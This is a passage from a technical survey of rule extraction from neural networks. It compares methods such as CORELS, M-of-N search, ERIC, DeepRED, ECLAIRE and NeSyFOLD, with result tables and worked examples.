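where ℓ is the share of training examples that the list gets wrong, K is the number of rules apart from the default, and λ is the price of a rule. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worthwhile only if it corrects more than 1% of the examples.

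There are too many lists to try them all, so CORELS uses branch and bound. It builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the lowest score any extension of an unfinished list could reach. Later rules cannot undo the mistakes of earlier ones, because the earlier rules have already classified those examples. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and is wrong on 5% of examples, which gives a score of 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08 at λ = 0.01. An unfinished list whose two rules are already wrong on 7% cannot score below 0.07 + 0.02 = 0.09, so CORELS discards it and every other list that begins with those two rules.

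Other bounds also shorten the search. With two classes, a list with no rules is wrong on at most half the examples, so at λ = 0.01 the optimal list has at most 50 rules. Each rule in it must also decide at least 1% of the examples. When no unfinished lists remain, the best list found is optimal for the training data among lists built from conditions the user prepared in advance. On data sets with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of examples, CORELS usually found the best list within seconds and proved it optimal within about ten minutes.

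Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared the two algorithms on small fully connected networks. One network rated cars and had hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons. Another predicted where a protein is located in *E. coli* and had one hidden layer of 100 neurons. They ran both algorithms at two settings on each layer.

| Layer | CORELS: complexity | CORELS: fidelity | M-of-N: complexity | M-of-N: fidelity |
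|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, layer 1, longer rules | 0.124 | 93.4% | 0.131 | 90.3% |
| Cars, layer 1, shorter rules | 0.040 | 87.3% | 0.031 | 85.4% |
| Cars, layer 2, longer rules | 0.079 | 99.4% | 0.069 | 98.6% |
| Cars, layer 2, shorter rules | 0.053 | 99.1% | 0.057 | 98.4% |
| *E. coli*, layer 1, longer rules | 0.287 | 92.6% | 0.189 | 90.2% |
| *E. coli*, layer 1, shorter rules | 0.165 | 91.6% | 0.132 | 89.4% |

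Odense and d'Avila Garcez describe the M-of-N rules as only marginally worse than those from CORELS. The gap ranges from less than 1 percentage point to about 3. Where it is largest, the M-of-N rules make almost 50% more mistakes (9.7% instead of 6.6%) at about the same complexity. The M-of-N search took a second on each of these layers, whereas CORELS took half an hour at one setting. On a network that recognised promoters in DNA, CORELS ran out of memory, while the M-of-N search took 700 seconds and found rules with a fidelity of 89%.

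The comparison is inexact because the two algorithms penalise different things. CORELS penalises the number of rules, so a rule with one condition adds the same penalty as a rule with three, while the M-of-N measure depends on the total number of conditions. A list that is optimal for CORELS may therefore be less accurate than another list with the same number of conditions. The networks also had few inputs. A neuron in a convolutional network can have hundreds of correlated inputs, and the weight order is least reliable in such cases.

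For networks too large for the search, Odense's thesis gives a faster algorithm that works directly from the weights. It chooses the smallest M for which the unit should be more likely on than off, even if all the other inputs make it less likely to be on. Odense tested it on 12 very small restricted Boltzmann machines, two-layer networks whose units switch on at random with probabilities that depend on their inputs. Each had learned a simple logical function such as "and" or "or". The average error was between 0.10 and 0.16, compared with 0.17 to 0.36 for an earlier algorithm that produced plain conjunctions. Both algorithms took a fraction of a second.

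### Results for each layer on handwritten digits

The main experiment used three networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each had a convolutional layer with 16 filters, another with 8, a dense layer with 128 units and a softmax layer with 10. The first network used ReLU in its convolutional layers. The second used the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The first three layers of the third network were trained as an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its own input and needs no labels. Its softmax layer was trained separately afterwards.

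Odense and d'Avila Garcez took the inputs for every rule from the network itself, so that mistakes in one layer's rules could not carry over into the next. They tested the rules on 5,000 images. Repeating the search at different values of β gave them a curve of error against complexity for each layer.

The lowest error in each layer was about the same for the ReLU and tanh networks, but in the first three layers the tanh rules could be made much shorter before the error rose noticeably. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest that this is because tanh saturates, meaning that once its input is large, increasing it further barely changes the output. Fewer inputs may then have a small but relevant effect. Saturated activations are also nearly binary, so thresholding them discards less information.

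The dense layer was the hardest to describe in both networks. Its units have far more inputs than units in the first layer, and many of these inputs seem too weak individually to include in a rule but strong enough together to change the result. Frosst and Hinton had predicted something similar when they argued that networks rely on very many weak regularities.

Rules for the autoencoder's second layer had a lower error than those for the ReLU network's at every level of complexity. Compared with the tanh network's rules, they had a lower error at medium length (6.1% at a complexity of 0.144, against 6.6% at 0.18) but a higher one when short (9.6% at 0.053, against 8.4% at 0.048). In the autoencoder's dense layer, the error rose significantly only when the average complexity fell below 0.08, so this layer was easier to describe with rules than the dense layers of the other two networks.

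Some errors remained in the hidden layers however long the rules became. There are at least three possible reasons: a threshold discards the size of each activation, the weight order excludes some rules, and an M-of-N rule gives every literal the same weight. The last restriction matters even for neurons with few inputs. Suppose a neuron has four binary inputs with weights of 3, 1, 1 and 1, and is active when their weighted sum exceeds 2.5. No M-of-N rule can express this neuron's behavior, because it is active if either the first input is on or the other three all are. The experiments do not show how much each restriction contributes to the remaining error.

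### The final layer

The softmax layer was the exception. In the networks trained end to end on labelled images, short rules predicted its units almost perfectly, with an average error of about 0.013 (again reading the printed percentage as a fraction) and an average complexity of 0.087. With 128 inputs, that is roughly the complexity of a 6-of-11 rule.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez then trained two more networks. One recognised the 40 people in the Olivetti collection of face photographs, and the other classified the clothing in Fashion-MNIST. The "accuracy" in their table is fidelity, averaged over the rules for the individual output units:

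| Data set | Inputs to the final layer | Complexity (β = 0) | Fidelity (β = 0) | Complexity (β = 0.1) | Fidelity (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olivetti faces | 256 | 0.03 | 100% | 0.024 | 99.9% |
| MNIST | 128 | 0.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,024 | 0.28 | 99.3% | 0.06 | 98.8% |

A small penalty on complexity made the MNIST rules much shorter and lowered fidelity by less than one percentage point. By the formula for C, a rule with a complexity of 0.7 and 128 possible inputs must have at least about 90 literals, while one with a complexity of 0.06 can be as short as 3-of-9. The network seems to need only a few of its 128 units to recognise each digit.

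The same score of 0.06 is less impressive for Fashion-MNIST, where there are 1,024 possible inputs. It corresponds to more than 10¹⁸ conditions, and an M-of-N rule of that length must list about 60 literals. That is a small share of the inputs, but too many for a readable rule. Odense writes that a dozen inputs are often enough, which fits the scores for MNIST and the faces but not the score for Fashion-MNIST.

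Each class's literal is rarely true, so always predicting "false" would give a fidelity of about 90% for one digit in ten and 97.5% for one person among 40. The extracted rules clearly beat these baselines, but by less than a score of 99% suggests. The Olivetti test was also run on the entire data set, including the images used to train the network.

The average error per rule can also be much lower than the share of images with at least one wrong literal. If each of the ten MNIST rules is wrong on 1.3% of images and the mistakes fall on different images, then 13% of images have at least one wrong literal. Rules found separately can also conflict. Wurm calls a set of rules contradictory if no network could satisfy all of them. For example, if two rules give different digits a probability above 0.5 for the same image, no softmax layer could satisfy both, because its probabilities sum to 1.

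The paper contradicts itself about the autoencoder. In the abstract, Odense and d'Avila Garcez describe the softmax layer as "highly explainable" in both convolutional networks and autoencoders. In the results, they report that they could not extract accurate rules of any complexity from the softmax layer trained on top of the autoencoder. In the thesis, Odense agrees with the results, writing that the final layer was easy to explain across several data sets but not when the training procedure changed, and concludes that this explainability is mainly a product of how the network learns.

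This is plausible, because ordinary training adjusts the last hidden layer to make the classes easy to separate. An autoencoder's hidden layers learn to preserve the image, whether or not any single unit helps tell digits apart. The softmax layer therefore has to combine many units, which a short rule cannot do.

Odense ran a preliminary test of this idea using principal component analysis, which replaces a layer's activations with uncorrelated weighted sums of them. He based the literals on these sums instead of on single neurons. The autoencoder's final layer became much easier to describe, while the final layers of the other networks became about as hard to describe as the autoencoder's had been. For most of the hidden layers, the difficulty hardly changed. The length of a final-layer rule therefore depends heavily on what its literals refer to, and single neurons are the right choice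 only for some networks.

### Trying out the final-layer rules

For person 32 in the Olivetti collection, the extracted rule agreed with the network on every image:

H ← 3-of-{H71, H154, ¬H228, ¬H238, ¬H246}

The rule uses five of the 256 units but does not show what they detect. Odense investigated this with LIME, which blanks out parts of an image and estimates how much each part affects a chosen output. For one photograph, the base of the neck mattered to all three literals he examined, while the area above the right eye mattered to the network's prediction but to none of the three literals. The important regions for unit 154 also varied between photographs, so he could not clearly name the rule's symbols, even though the rule was exact and had only five literals.

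Another experiment replaced the softmax layer with the rules and tested the result on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to make the network fail. Out of 1,000 such images of digits, the original network classified none correctly, while the most complex rules classified 376 correctly and the shortest rules 192. On 400 faces altered by the same method, the most complex rules classified 12.5% correctly. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the images were chosen to be ones the original network got wrong. A fair comparison would also include images designed to make the rules fail.

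### What this means for the distributed-representation objection

The results support much of what Frosst and Hinton argued. The short rules for the softmax layer are consistent with their objection, which already made an exception for the effects of units in the last hidden layer. But the rules do show that giving up on understanding all individual hidden units goes too far for networks trained in the usual way.

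Deeper layers were not always harder to describe with rules. In the car network, the second layer was much easier to describe than the first. In the ReLU and tanh networks, the dense layer was harder than the convolutional layers before it and the softmax layer after it. In the autoencoder, only the softmax layer lacked accurate rules. The activation function and the training procedure mattered at least as much as a layer's position.

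The evidence does not prove that the hidden layers have no readable rules. Odense and d'Avila Garcez conclude that their results "at least tentatively back up the idea" that extraction from these layers is impractical, but acknowledge that a more thorough search could find simpler and more accurate rules. The comparison with CORELS suggests that the gain might be only a few percentage points, but it covers networks much simpler than the ones where the search failed. Better literals may help more than a better search. The thesis suggests giving each neuron several thresholds, which would make the rules longer, or learning which combinations of neurons to use as literals.

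The experiments bear only on the length of rules, so they leave untested the claim that single neurons lack a clear meaning.

### Later work

The networks in these experiments had four layers and classified small greyscale images. Later researchers found similarly small sets of relevant features in much larger networks, but mostly by changing the final layer instead of describing the existing one. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) reports that a final layer for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, can use about 20 features per class instead of 2,048 with little loss of accuracy. For classifiers of toxic comments, fewer than ten features per class were enough, and the sparse layer performed better on new examples than the full one. These layers compute weighted sums of continuous activations, so they don't lose information through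 binarisation, but they are not logical rules.

*QPM* (2025) goes further and gives each ImageNet class five features. As *MonoQPM* (2026) describes the procedure, an optimisation algorithm selects a small set of features, favouring ones that differ from one another, and assigns them to the classes they correlate with. Every weight in the final layer is either 0 or 1. Further training adapts the features to their classes while the assignments stay fixed. A class's score is the sum of its features, so each feature has equal weight, as in an M-of-N rule, but the features remain continuous and there is no fixed M. This short description is accurate because the final layer was designed to have this form, so it doesn't show how short a faithful description of an ordinary network could be.

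NEUROLOGIC, whose purity measure appeared in the discussion of thresholds, does extract rules from an existing network. Geng and colleagues think layer-by-layer extraction takes too much computation for large networks, so they choose one layer and link its literals directly to the class. For each class, the method records every combination of truth values found in the training examples. If the combinations for four literals are (1,1,1,1), (1,1,1,0) and (1,1,0,1), the initial rule is a disjunction of three conjunctions. A decision tree then condenses these rules into a shorter set.

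On four small non-image benchmarks, the condensed rules had average fidelities between 90.3% and 92.7%, with about 4 to 11 conjunctions per rule set. On one of these benchmarks, MAGIC, NEUROLOGIC took 17 seconds and produced 6 conjunctions with a fidelity of 90.8%. ECLAIRE, an earlier method that works through the layers, took 240 seconds and produced 392 conjunctions with a fidelity of 87.4%. CGXPLAIN, which also works through the layers, took 45 seconds and produced about 7 conjunctions with a fidelity of 91.5%, so going through every layer is not always much slower or less accurate.

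## Chaining rules through several layers

A rule that predicts one filter from the filters in the previous layer explains only one step of the network's computation. Explaining an output in terms of early filters requires the rules for neighbouring layers to work together as one program.

Rules from different layers can be joined in two ways. A layered program keeps the rules for each layer separate and evaluates them in order, so that the conclusions of one layer become the conditions of the next. A flat rule set replaces each condition about a hidden neuron with the rules that predict that neuron, until only conditions about the earliest layer remain. Flat rules explain a prediction in a single step, but there can be far more of them.

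### Why chaining is harder than describing each layer

When Odense and d'Avila Garcez tested the rules for a layer, every rule received the network's own truth values as input. When the rules are chained into a program, only the first set receives those values, and later rules receive the predictions of earlier ones. Suppose a rule has five literals, each predicted correctly 97% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, all five are right on 0.97⁵ ≈ 86% of images. This would rise to 97% if the mistakes always fell on the same images, and drop to 85% if no two fell on the same image.

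More layers make this worse. Suppose, pessimistically, that a rule is right 97% of the time when all five of its inputs are right, and always wrong otherwise. Literals in the second layer of rules are then right 0.97 × 0.97⁵ ≈ 83% of the time, and those in the third only 39%. But a wrong input often leaves the conclusion unchanged. A 3-of-5 rule whose literals are all true fails only if at least three of the five predictions are wrong, which happens about 0.03% of the time. If exactly three literals are true, it fails about 8% of the time. Errors therefore build up fastest when many images lie close to the point where a conclusion changes.

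The literals of neighbouring layers also have to match. In the method of Odense and d'Avila Garcez, each rule has its own thresholds for its inputs. If one rule uses "x > 0.2" and another uses "x > 0.5", a rule from the layer below that predicts "x > 0.4" matches neither. A program needs either one fixed threshold per neuron or a separate set of rules for every threshold in use.

Even when the literals match, learning rules from the network's own truth values does not account for how well the earlier rules can predict each literal. A rule may then depend on a literal that is highly informative in the network but that the program usually predicts incorrectly.

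Finally, substitution multiplies the number of rules. Suppose every rule has three conditions and every condition has two alternative rules that predict it. Substituting once turns a single rule into 2³ = 8 rules with nine conditions each. Substituting again turns each of these into 2⁹ = 512 rules, for a total of 4,096. A layered program would need at most 1 + 6 + 36 = 43 rules for the same three steps.

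These problems have led at least one project to switch from a decompositional method to a pedagogical one. Sato and Tsukimoto (2020) report in *Rule Extraction from convolutional neural networks* that their earlier decompositional method had extremely low accuracy when the fully connected part of the network had hidden layers.

### How ERIC builds a layered program

ERIC keeps the numerical network up to a chosen layer, which Townsend and colleagues call the logical entry point, and replaces everything after that layer with rules. It builds them as follows:

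1. Run the training images through the network and binarise every filter from the entry point onwards, with the filter's mean norm as the threshold.
2. Give each class a literal that is true when the network predicts that class.
3. Starting at the output and moving back towards the entry point, grow one decision tree for each class and each filter. The tests in a tree are literals about the layer before it.
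4. Turn every path that ends in "active" into a rule.
5. Merge rules that can be combined.

In VGG16, the class rules use the last convolutional layer and skip the hidden dense layers. ERIC is therefore mostly decompositional, but it treats the skipped layers as a black box.

The trees resemble those of C4.5, except that they choose tests by the Gini index instead of entropy. If a share p of the images at a node activates the target filter, the Gini index is 2p(1 − p), which is 0 when all or none of the images activate the filter and 0.5 when half do. Two settings limit the size of a tree. The maximum depth d limits each rule to d + 1 conditions. The stopping limit α ends a branch when its share of the parent's images is less than α. For example, if α = 0.01 and the parent has 1,000 images, a branch with fewer than ten images stops splitting.

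Merging removes conditions that do not affect the conclusion, so A ∧ B → C and A ∧ ¬B → C become A → C. It also combines rules with the same conditions but different conclusions, turning A → B and A → C into A → B ∧ C.

ERIC writes rules only for when a filter is active. A filter after the entry point counts as inactive unless some rule makes it active, a convention called default negation. This roughly halves the work, but if no rule fires for a filter that is active in the network, the program treats it as inactive, which can trigger a wrong rule in the next layer.

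To classify a new image, the network computes its activations up to the entry point, where ERIC binarises them. ERIC then uses the rules to infer every later truth value, although it learned those rules from the network's own truth values.

Norms discard position, and position matters more in a chain of rules than in a single layer. A filter in layer 13 responds to patterns from layer 12 in a particular arrangement, such as a wheel below a window, and rules about norms cannot distinguish that arrangement from any other.

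### Tests on road scenes

Townsend and colleagues took five kinds of road scene from Places and trained a separate VGG16 network on each of the ten possible sets of three. They then extracted programs from single layers between the eighth and thirteenth convolutional layers, with tree depths from 1 to 5 and α = 0.01. Layer 13 and depth 5 gave the best accuracy on the validation images, which Townsend and colleagues had set aside for choosing settings. With these settings, the results on the test images were:

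| Scenes | Network accuracy | Program accuracy | Loss (points) | Rules | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, driveway, forest | 90.2% | 81.6% | 8.6 | 31 | 171 |
| Desert, driveway, highway | 83.6% | 75.0% | 8.6 | 32 | 176 |
| Desert, driveway, street | 93.3% | 76.1% | 17.2 | 34 | 183 |
| Desert, forest, highway | 81.5% | 81.4% | 0.1 | 36 | 196 |
| Desert, forest, street | 94.7% | 90.3% | 4.4 | 25 | 127 |
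| Desert, highway, street | 86.2% | 78.7% | 7.5 | 36 | 194 |
| Driveway, forest, highway | 83.0% | 81.0% | 2.0 | 31 | 167 |
| Driveway, forest, street | 90.9% | 69.6% | 21.3 | 33 | 181 |
| Driveway, highway, street | 88.1% | 78.0% | 10.1 | 36 | 197 |
| Forest, highway, street | 87.1% | 71.6% | 15.5 | 34 | 185 |

The average loss was about 9.5 points. Each program used between 33 and 56 different literals, so most of the layer's 512 filters did not appear in it. The loss on the validation images was about 15 points when averaged over all layers and depths instead of the best ones.

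The size of a program is a poor indicator of its quality. Two programs with 36 rules lost 0.1 and 10.1 points. Townsend and colleagues also write that the programs' accuracy, averaged over all layers and depths, correlates with that of the networks. Across the ten results in the table, however, the correlation is only about 0.16, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar answers. For desert, forest and highway, the network and the program were each wrong on about 18.5% of the test images, so they could have disagreed on up to 37% if their errors fell on different images.

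The multi-layer test used only desert, forest and street, the set with the most accurate program. Townsend and colleagues started with layer 13 and added one earlier layer at a time, down to layer 8. They kept the depth at 5 but raised α to 0.1 to keep the number of combinations from growing too large. As they added layers, accuracy fell and the program grew exponentially.

Chaining is probably not the only reason for the lower accuracy. Programs that linked a single early layer directly to the classes also tended to be less accurate than those that used a late layer. Comparing a direct program from layer 8 with a chained program from the same layer would show how much the intermediate steps reduce accuracy. The existing results can't be compared this way because the two experiments used different stopping limits and the single-layer results are averages over all ten sets.

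In a layered program, each layer adds at most 512 trees of limited depth, so the number of conditions cannot keep growing exponentially. But a single layer can still add tens of thousands of conditions, far too many to read.

### The rule "crowd and not grass implies street"

The program for desert, forest and street has 25 rules. The first is

Crowd ∧ ¬Grass → street

Here "Crowd" means that filter 334 of layer 13 is active, and "Grass" means that filter 500 is active. Townsend and colleagues named each filter by looking at the ten training images that activated it most strongly. The images for filter 334 showed streets with crowds of people, and those for filter 500 showed deserts with patches of grass.

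The rule uses only two of the 512 filters. To apply it to a photograph, ERIC computes the norms of their feature maps and compares each with its threshold. If filter 334's norm is above its threshold and filter 500's is not, the program predicts a street.

The rule works because the network had to distinguish only three kinds of scene, and people rarely appear on desert or forest roads. It is false as a general description of streets, since crowds also gather on beaches and some streets have grass verges. If driveways or beaches were added as classes, the same two literals might no longer be enough.

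The rule also led the program to classify a forest photograph with people and no visible grass as a street, the same mistake the network made. Another rule predicts a desert when the grass filter is active and three tree filters are not. It misclassified a forest road with few trees and some grass beside it, as did the network. These examples suggest that the rules capture something about the network's errors, but Townsend and colleagues show only three such examples, and a count of shared and unshared mistakes would be stronger evidence. The paper's verbal translations of two other rules also don't match the formulas it lists.

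Some filters were hard to name, and others seemed to respond to almost the same thing. Research Outreach's *Understanding neural networks with neural-symbolic integration* (2021), a feature approved by ERIC's developers, explains that these problems led them to change how the network learns. Their method, Elite BackPropagation, trains the network so that each class depends on a handful of filters that activate rarely but strongly. ERIC then produces rules with fewer literals and higher fidelity. The team later applied ERIC to traffic signs with up to 43 classes.

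### DeepRED and the cost of substitution

*DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) produces flat rules from input to output. It extends CRED, an older method for networks with one hidden layer, and solves the problem of matching thresholds by letting each tree decide which literals the next one must explain:

1. For one class, grow a C4.5 tree that predicts the network's answer from the activations of the last hidden layer. Each test in the tree compares one neuron with a threshold.
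2. For every different test in that tree, grow another tree that predicts whether the test is true from the activations of the layer before.
3. Continue until the trees use only the network's inputs.
4. Starting at the output, replace each test with the rules that predict it.
5. After each replacement, delete rules that can never be true and conditions that add nothing, then move back another layer.

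In an example from CRED, the rule for class 1 is "h₂ > 0.5 and h₁ ≤ 0.6", where h₁ and h₂ are hidden neurons. Three rules predict that h₂ > 0.5. One applies when input i₀ is above 0.5, and the other two apply when it is not and input i₁ has the value a or b. If three rules also predicted that h₁ ≤ 0.6, replacing both conditions would produce nine rules for class 1.

Some of these combinations contradict themselves. In an example from a talk by Zilke and colleagues, one neuron is above its threshold if h₁₂ ≤ 0.4 and another if h₁₂ > 0.4, each together with a further condition. If a rule needs both neurons to be above their thresholds, combining these conditions gives a rule that can never be true, so DeepRED removes it. Removing such combinations greatly reduces the time and memory needed.

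Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on five fully connected networks, four with two hidden layers and one with five. They limited each run to 24 hours and 10,000 megabytes of memory. Of the 141 runs, 65 (46%) failed, 54 of them because they ran out of memory, mostly while merging rules. Only 4 of 21 runs succeeded on a network that distinguished the handwritten digit 1 from the other digits, even though it had just 15 hidden neurons and 784 inputs. All four relied on a pruning step that first removed inputs the network didn't need.

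DeepRED's clearest success was on parity, the problem of deciding whether an odd number of eight binary inputs are 1. Zilke and colleagues built a network for it by hand and gave DeepRED 150 of the 256 possible input combinations. DeepRED's best rules agreed with the network on all the remaining 106, while a C4.5 tree trained on the network's outputs did no better than chance.

The hidden layers helped because they divided the problem into small parts. For a similar network with four inputs, the examples 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110 are enough. They include all four combinations of the first two inputs and of the last two, so the trees can learn each pair separately. A tree trained only on the network's inputs and outputs needs all sixteen examples.

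Merging the layers' rules into one flat set loses the compactness of a layered program. DeepRED's merged rules for eight inputs had 1,024 conditions, which is the minimum for a flat set of if-then rules of this kind, because it needs 128 rules with eight conditions each. A layered program could compare the inputs in pairs, then compare the results in pairs, until one result remains. This takes seven comparisons with four conditions each, or 28 conditions.

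The hidden layers did not always help on ordinary tasks. DeepRED found shorter rules than the black-box tree on an artificial task that trees handle badly, but the tree was clearly better on a similar task that suits trees. In a 2017 follow-up, *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz retrain the network before extracting rules. The retraining removes weights and makes activations easier to binarise by pushing them towards two extremes.

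### ECLAIRE's shorter route

In *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) trace DeepRED's exponential running time to its replacing conditions one at a time. Their method, ECLAIRE, replaces the whole body of a rule at once. It first finds rules that link each hidden layer directly to the network's answer. For each of these rules, it marks the training examples for which the body is true, then grows a decision tree that predicts this mark from the inputs. The paths that end in "true" become the final rules, and the rules from all layers vote on the class.

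In the CRED example, ECLAIRE would grow one tree for "h₂ > 0.5 and h₁ ≤ 0.6" instead of two trees whose rules must be combined. If two rules lead to trees with four and five "true" paths, the result is nine rules, because the path counts are added, not multiplied. Every final rule involves only two approximations, however deep the network is. With C5.0 as the tree algorithm, the running time grows at most in proportion to dN³m, where d is the number of hidden layers, N the number of examples and m the largest number of activations in a layer.

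Espinosa Zarlenga and her co-authors compared ECLAIRE with an improved version of DeepRED and with a black-box tree, which learned the network's answers from the inputs alone. The tasks were an artificial one called XOR, in which two of ten inputs determine the class, two classifications of breast tumours from gene activity, two particle-physics problems and the recognition of 26 letters. The networks were again fully connected. The table gives fidelity and the number of rules, averaged over five runs:

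| Task | DeepRED | ECLAIRE | Black-box tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 88.1%, 9,150 rules | 91.4%, 87 rules | 53.0%, 1 rule |
| Tumours, first task | 92.3%, 4,141 rules | 94.7%, 48 rules | 93.0%, 22 rules |
| Tumours, second task | 89.3%, 599 rules | 89.4%, 30 rules | 89.3%, 13 rules |
| Particles, MAGIC | 81.0%, 5,143 rules | 87.4%, 396 rules | 85.4%, 58 rules |
| Particles, MiniBooNE | 86.4%, 263 rules | 94.6%, 1,485 rules | 94.1%, 151 rules |
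| Letters | 4.1%, 16,203 rules | 55.7%, 1,219 rules | 60.3%, 468 rules |

ECLAIRE was much faster than DeepRED on most tasks, taking 4 seconds instead of 391 on XOR. DeepRED's results for letters were close to chance because its trees had to be kept very small for it to finish within the six-hour limit. Its rule sets also varied widely in size, with a standard deviation on XOR of about 16,000 rules, which was larger than the average. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to substitution, which multiplies small differences between trees.

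ECLAIRE compares less favourably with the black-box tree. Except on XOR, it gained at most 2 percentage points of fidelity over the tree and used two to ten times as many rules. On letters it did worse than the tree, although adding rules learned directly from the inputs raised its fidelity to 64.7%. Looking inside the network helps most when the hidden layers have solved a problem that a tree can't easily solve from the inputs.

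ECLAIRE also doesn't show how one hidden layer depends on another, which was part of the purpose of chaining. Its final rules refer only to inputs, so applying it unchanged to a convolutional network would produce rules about individual pixels.

### Convolutional rules from binary networks

*Rule Extraction From Binary Neural Networks With Convolutional Rules for Model Validation* (Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues, 2021) keeps the layers and moves each rule across the image like a filter. A rule's literals refer to relative positions. For example, a rule for a 2 × 2 patch might be "both upper pixels are white and both lower pixels are black". Evaluating this rule at every position gives a grid of truth values that shows where the image contains this edge. Unlike ERIC's norms, the grid preserves the arrangement of patterns for the next layer.

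The size of such a rule depends on the size of the filter. A 3 × 3 filter on a black-and-white image has nine inputs, so a rule with k conjunctions has at most 9k literals, whether the image is 28 or 1,000 pixels wide. In later layers the filter extends through every feature map, so a 3 × 3 filter over 16 maps has 144 inputs. The final dense layer is an exception because its number of inputs depends on the size of the image.

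The method requires a binary network, whose inputs and activations have only two values. Burkhardt and colleagues convert images by dithering, which imitates shades of grey with patterns of black and white dots. The sign function makes every activation either −1 or 1. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, which would prevent ordinary training. The training procedure therefore calculates slopes as if the function returned its input unchanged within a limited range.

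A search algorithm then finds a rule for each filter. It starts with k random conjunctions and repeatedly picks a patch that the rule gets wrong. If the rule should be true for this patch, the algorithm removes literals from one conjunction. If the rule should be false, the algorithm adds a literal to a conjunction that covers the patch. The user chooses k, which limits the length of the rule from the start. Max pooling needs no search, because the largest of several binary values is their disjunction.

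Burkhardt's method trains the rules for later layers on the output of the earlier rules, with the network's activations as the correct answers. The later rules can therefore correct mistakes that the earlier ones make regularly. A rule that does this no longer describes only the relationship between two layers of the network, because it also compensates for errors in the earlier rules. ERIC and DeepRED learn every step from the network's own activations, so their rules cannot adapt to earlier mistakes.

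Burkhardt and colleagues tested networks with two convolutional layers, a max-pooling layer and a dense layer on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. Each network separated one class from the rest, with half of the images in each group, and they did 30 runs per data set. The chained rules had higher fidelity on all three data sets than black-box rules, which were learned only from the network's inputs and answers. The difference was largest on CIFAR10. On the true labels, the chained rules were about as accurate as the black-box rules for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and slightly more accurate for CIFAR10, but always less accurate than the network.

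Decision trees gave more accurate rules than the search algorithm, but pictures of the trees' rules were harder to interpret. To draw a rule, Burkhardt and colleagues show required pixels in white, forbidden ones in black and irrelevant ones in grey, then add up the pictures for all conjunctions. With a large k, the sum resembles a blurred digit or item of clothing. However, these pictures came from a simpler network whose filters were as large as the image, and smaller filters gave no interpretable pictures of digits. The experiments therefore don't show that one rule can be both small and easy to recognise. Burkhardt and colleagues acknowledge that, on realistic data, the formulas are too large for people to inspect, and they see more promise in checking them by computer.

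### Recent alternatives to long chains

Some newer methods replace strict rules between layers with probabilities. *Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks* (2024) describes a network that represents each intermediate layer by discrete patterns. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them, relates the patterns in neighbouring layers. On small-image benchmarks, the convolutional network performed as well as a conventional one of the same size. Probabilities can express that one pattern usually leads to another, which a true-or-false rule cannot. However, the method needs a network designed for it.

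Other work from 2025 and 2026 shortens the chain or avoids it. NEUROLOGIC links one chosen layer directly to the classes. In 2025, Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues trained one network to classify image patches and a convolutional network on the resulting probabilities. Their rules combine these probabilities with pixel values, so a reader can see which regions mattered without following the convolutional layers.

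*Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first trains a smaller network to imitate the original. Each neuron in the smaller network has its own learned activation curve, and the points where the curve turns divide the neuron's range into intervals. The rules use these intervals as literals, so a neuron can have several thresholds without a separate search for them. The rules reduced the use of one type of hardware component by up to 89%, but lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. The method is for feed-forward networks, mostly on tabular data, and its rules describe the smaller network rather than the layers of the original.

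## Replacing the last layers with a rule set

Chains of rules lose accuracy and grow quickly, so several research groups extract only one set of rules, for the end of the network. They keep all the convolutional layers, binarise the filters of the last one and replace the dense layers with a logic program that determines the class. The rules can then use the filters most likely to respond to whole objects, and binarisation happens only once.

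A rule set can either explain the dense layers by imitating them or replace them. These aims require different training labels and tests, but researchers often pursue both at once.

### How NeSyFOLD learns its rules

Padalkar and colleagues pass every training image through a trained VGG16 network and binarise the norm of each filter in the last convolutional layer, using the threshold formula described earlier. This produces a table of 1s and 0s with one row per image and one column per filter, plus a column for the class. With 4,000 training images each of bathrooms and bedrooms, the table has 8,000 rows and 512 filter columns.

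This is ordinary tabular data, so NeSyFOLD can hand it to a general rule-learning algorithm. It uses FOLD-SE-M, the version for several classes of an algorithm that Wang and Gupta (2022), in *FOLD-SE*, designed to produce few rules even from large data sets. The algorithm learns default rules, which hold unless an exception applies. Wang and Gupta illustrate them with birds:

flies ← bird ∧ ¬ab1

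ab1 ← penguin ∧ ¬ab2

ab2 ← super-penguin

The symbol "ab" stands for "abnormal". With default negation, which ERIC also uses, a sparrow flies because no rule makes it abnormal. A penguin is an exception, and a super-penguin, an imaginary penguin that can fly, is an exception to that exception.

FOLD-SE-M learns such rules from the table as follows:

1. Choose the most common class among the remaining images, a step that comes from *FOLD-RM* (2022).
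2. Start with a rule that gives this class to every image, and add the literal that best separates the class from the others.
3. Keep adding literals until the number of images that the rule gets wrong is at most a fixed multiple of the number it gets right. This multiple is called the ratio.
4. Look for exceptions among the images that satisfy the rule. The wrongly included images become the ones to find, and the algorithm calls itself to learn rules for them.
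5. Reject the rule if it applies to fewer correct images than a minimum called the tail.
6. Set aside the images that the rule has dealt with and return to step 1.

Suppose the table holds 100 bathrooms and 80 bedrooms, and the ratio is 0.5. The algorithm starts with bathrooms. Filter 54 is active on 90 bathrooms and 30 bedrooms, so the rule "bathroom if filter 54 is active" is right 90 times and wrong 30 times. Thirty is less than half of 90, so the algorithm stops adding conditions and looks for exceptions among these 120 images. Filter 3 is active on 28 of the 30 bedrooms but only 2 of the 90 bathrooms, which gives

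bathroom ← F54 ∧ ¬ab1

ab1 ← F3

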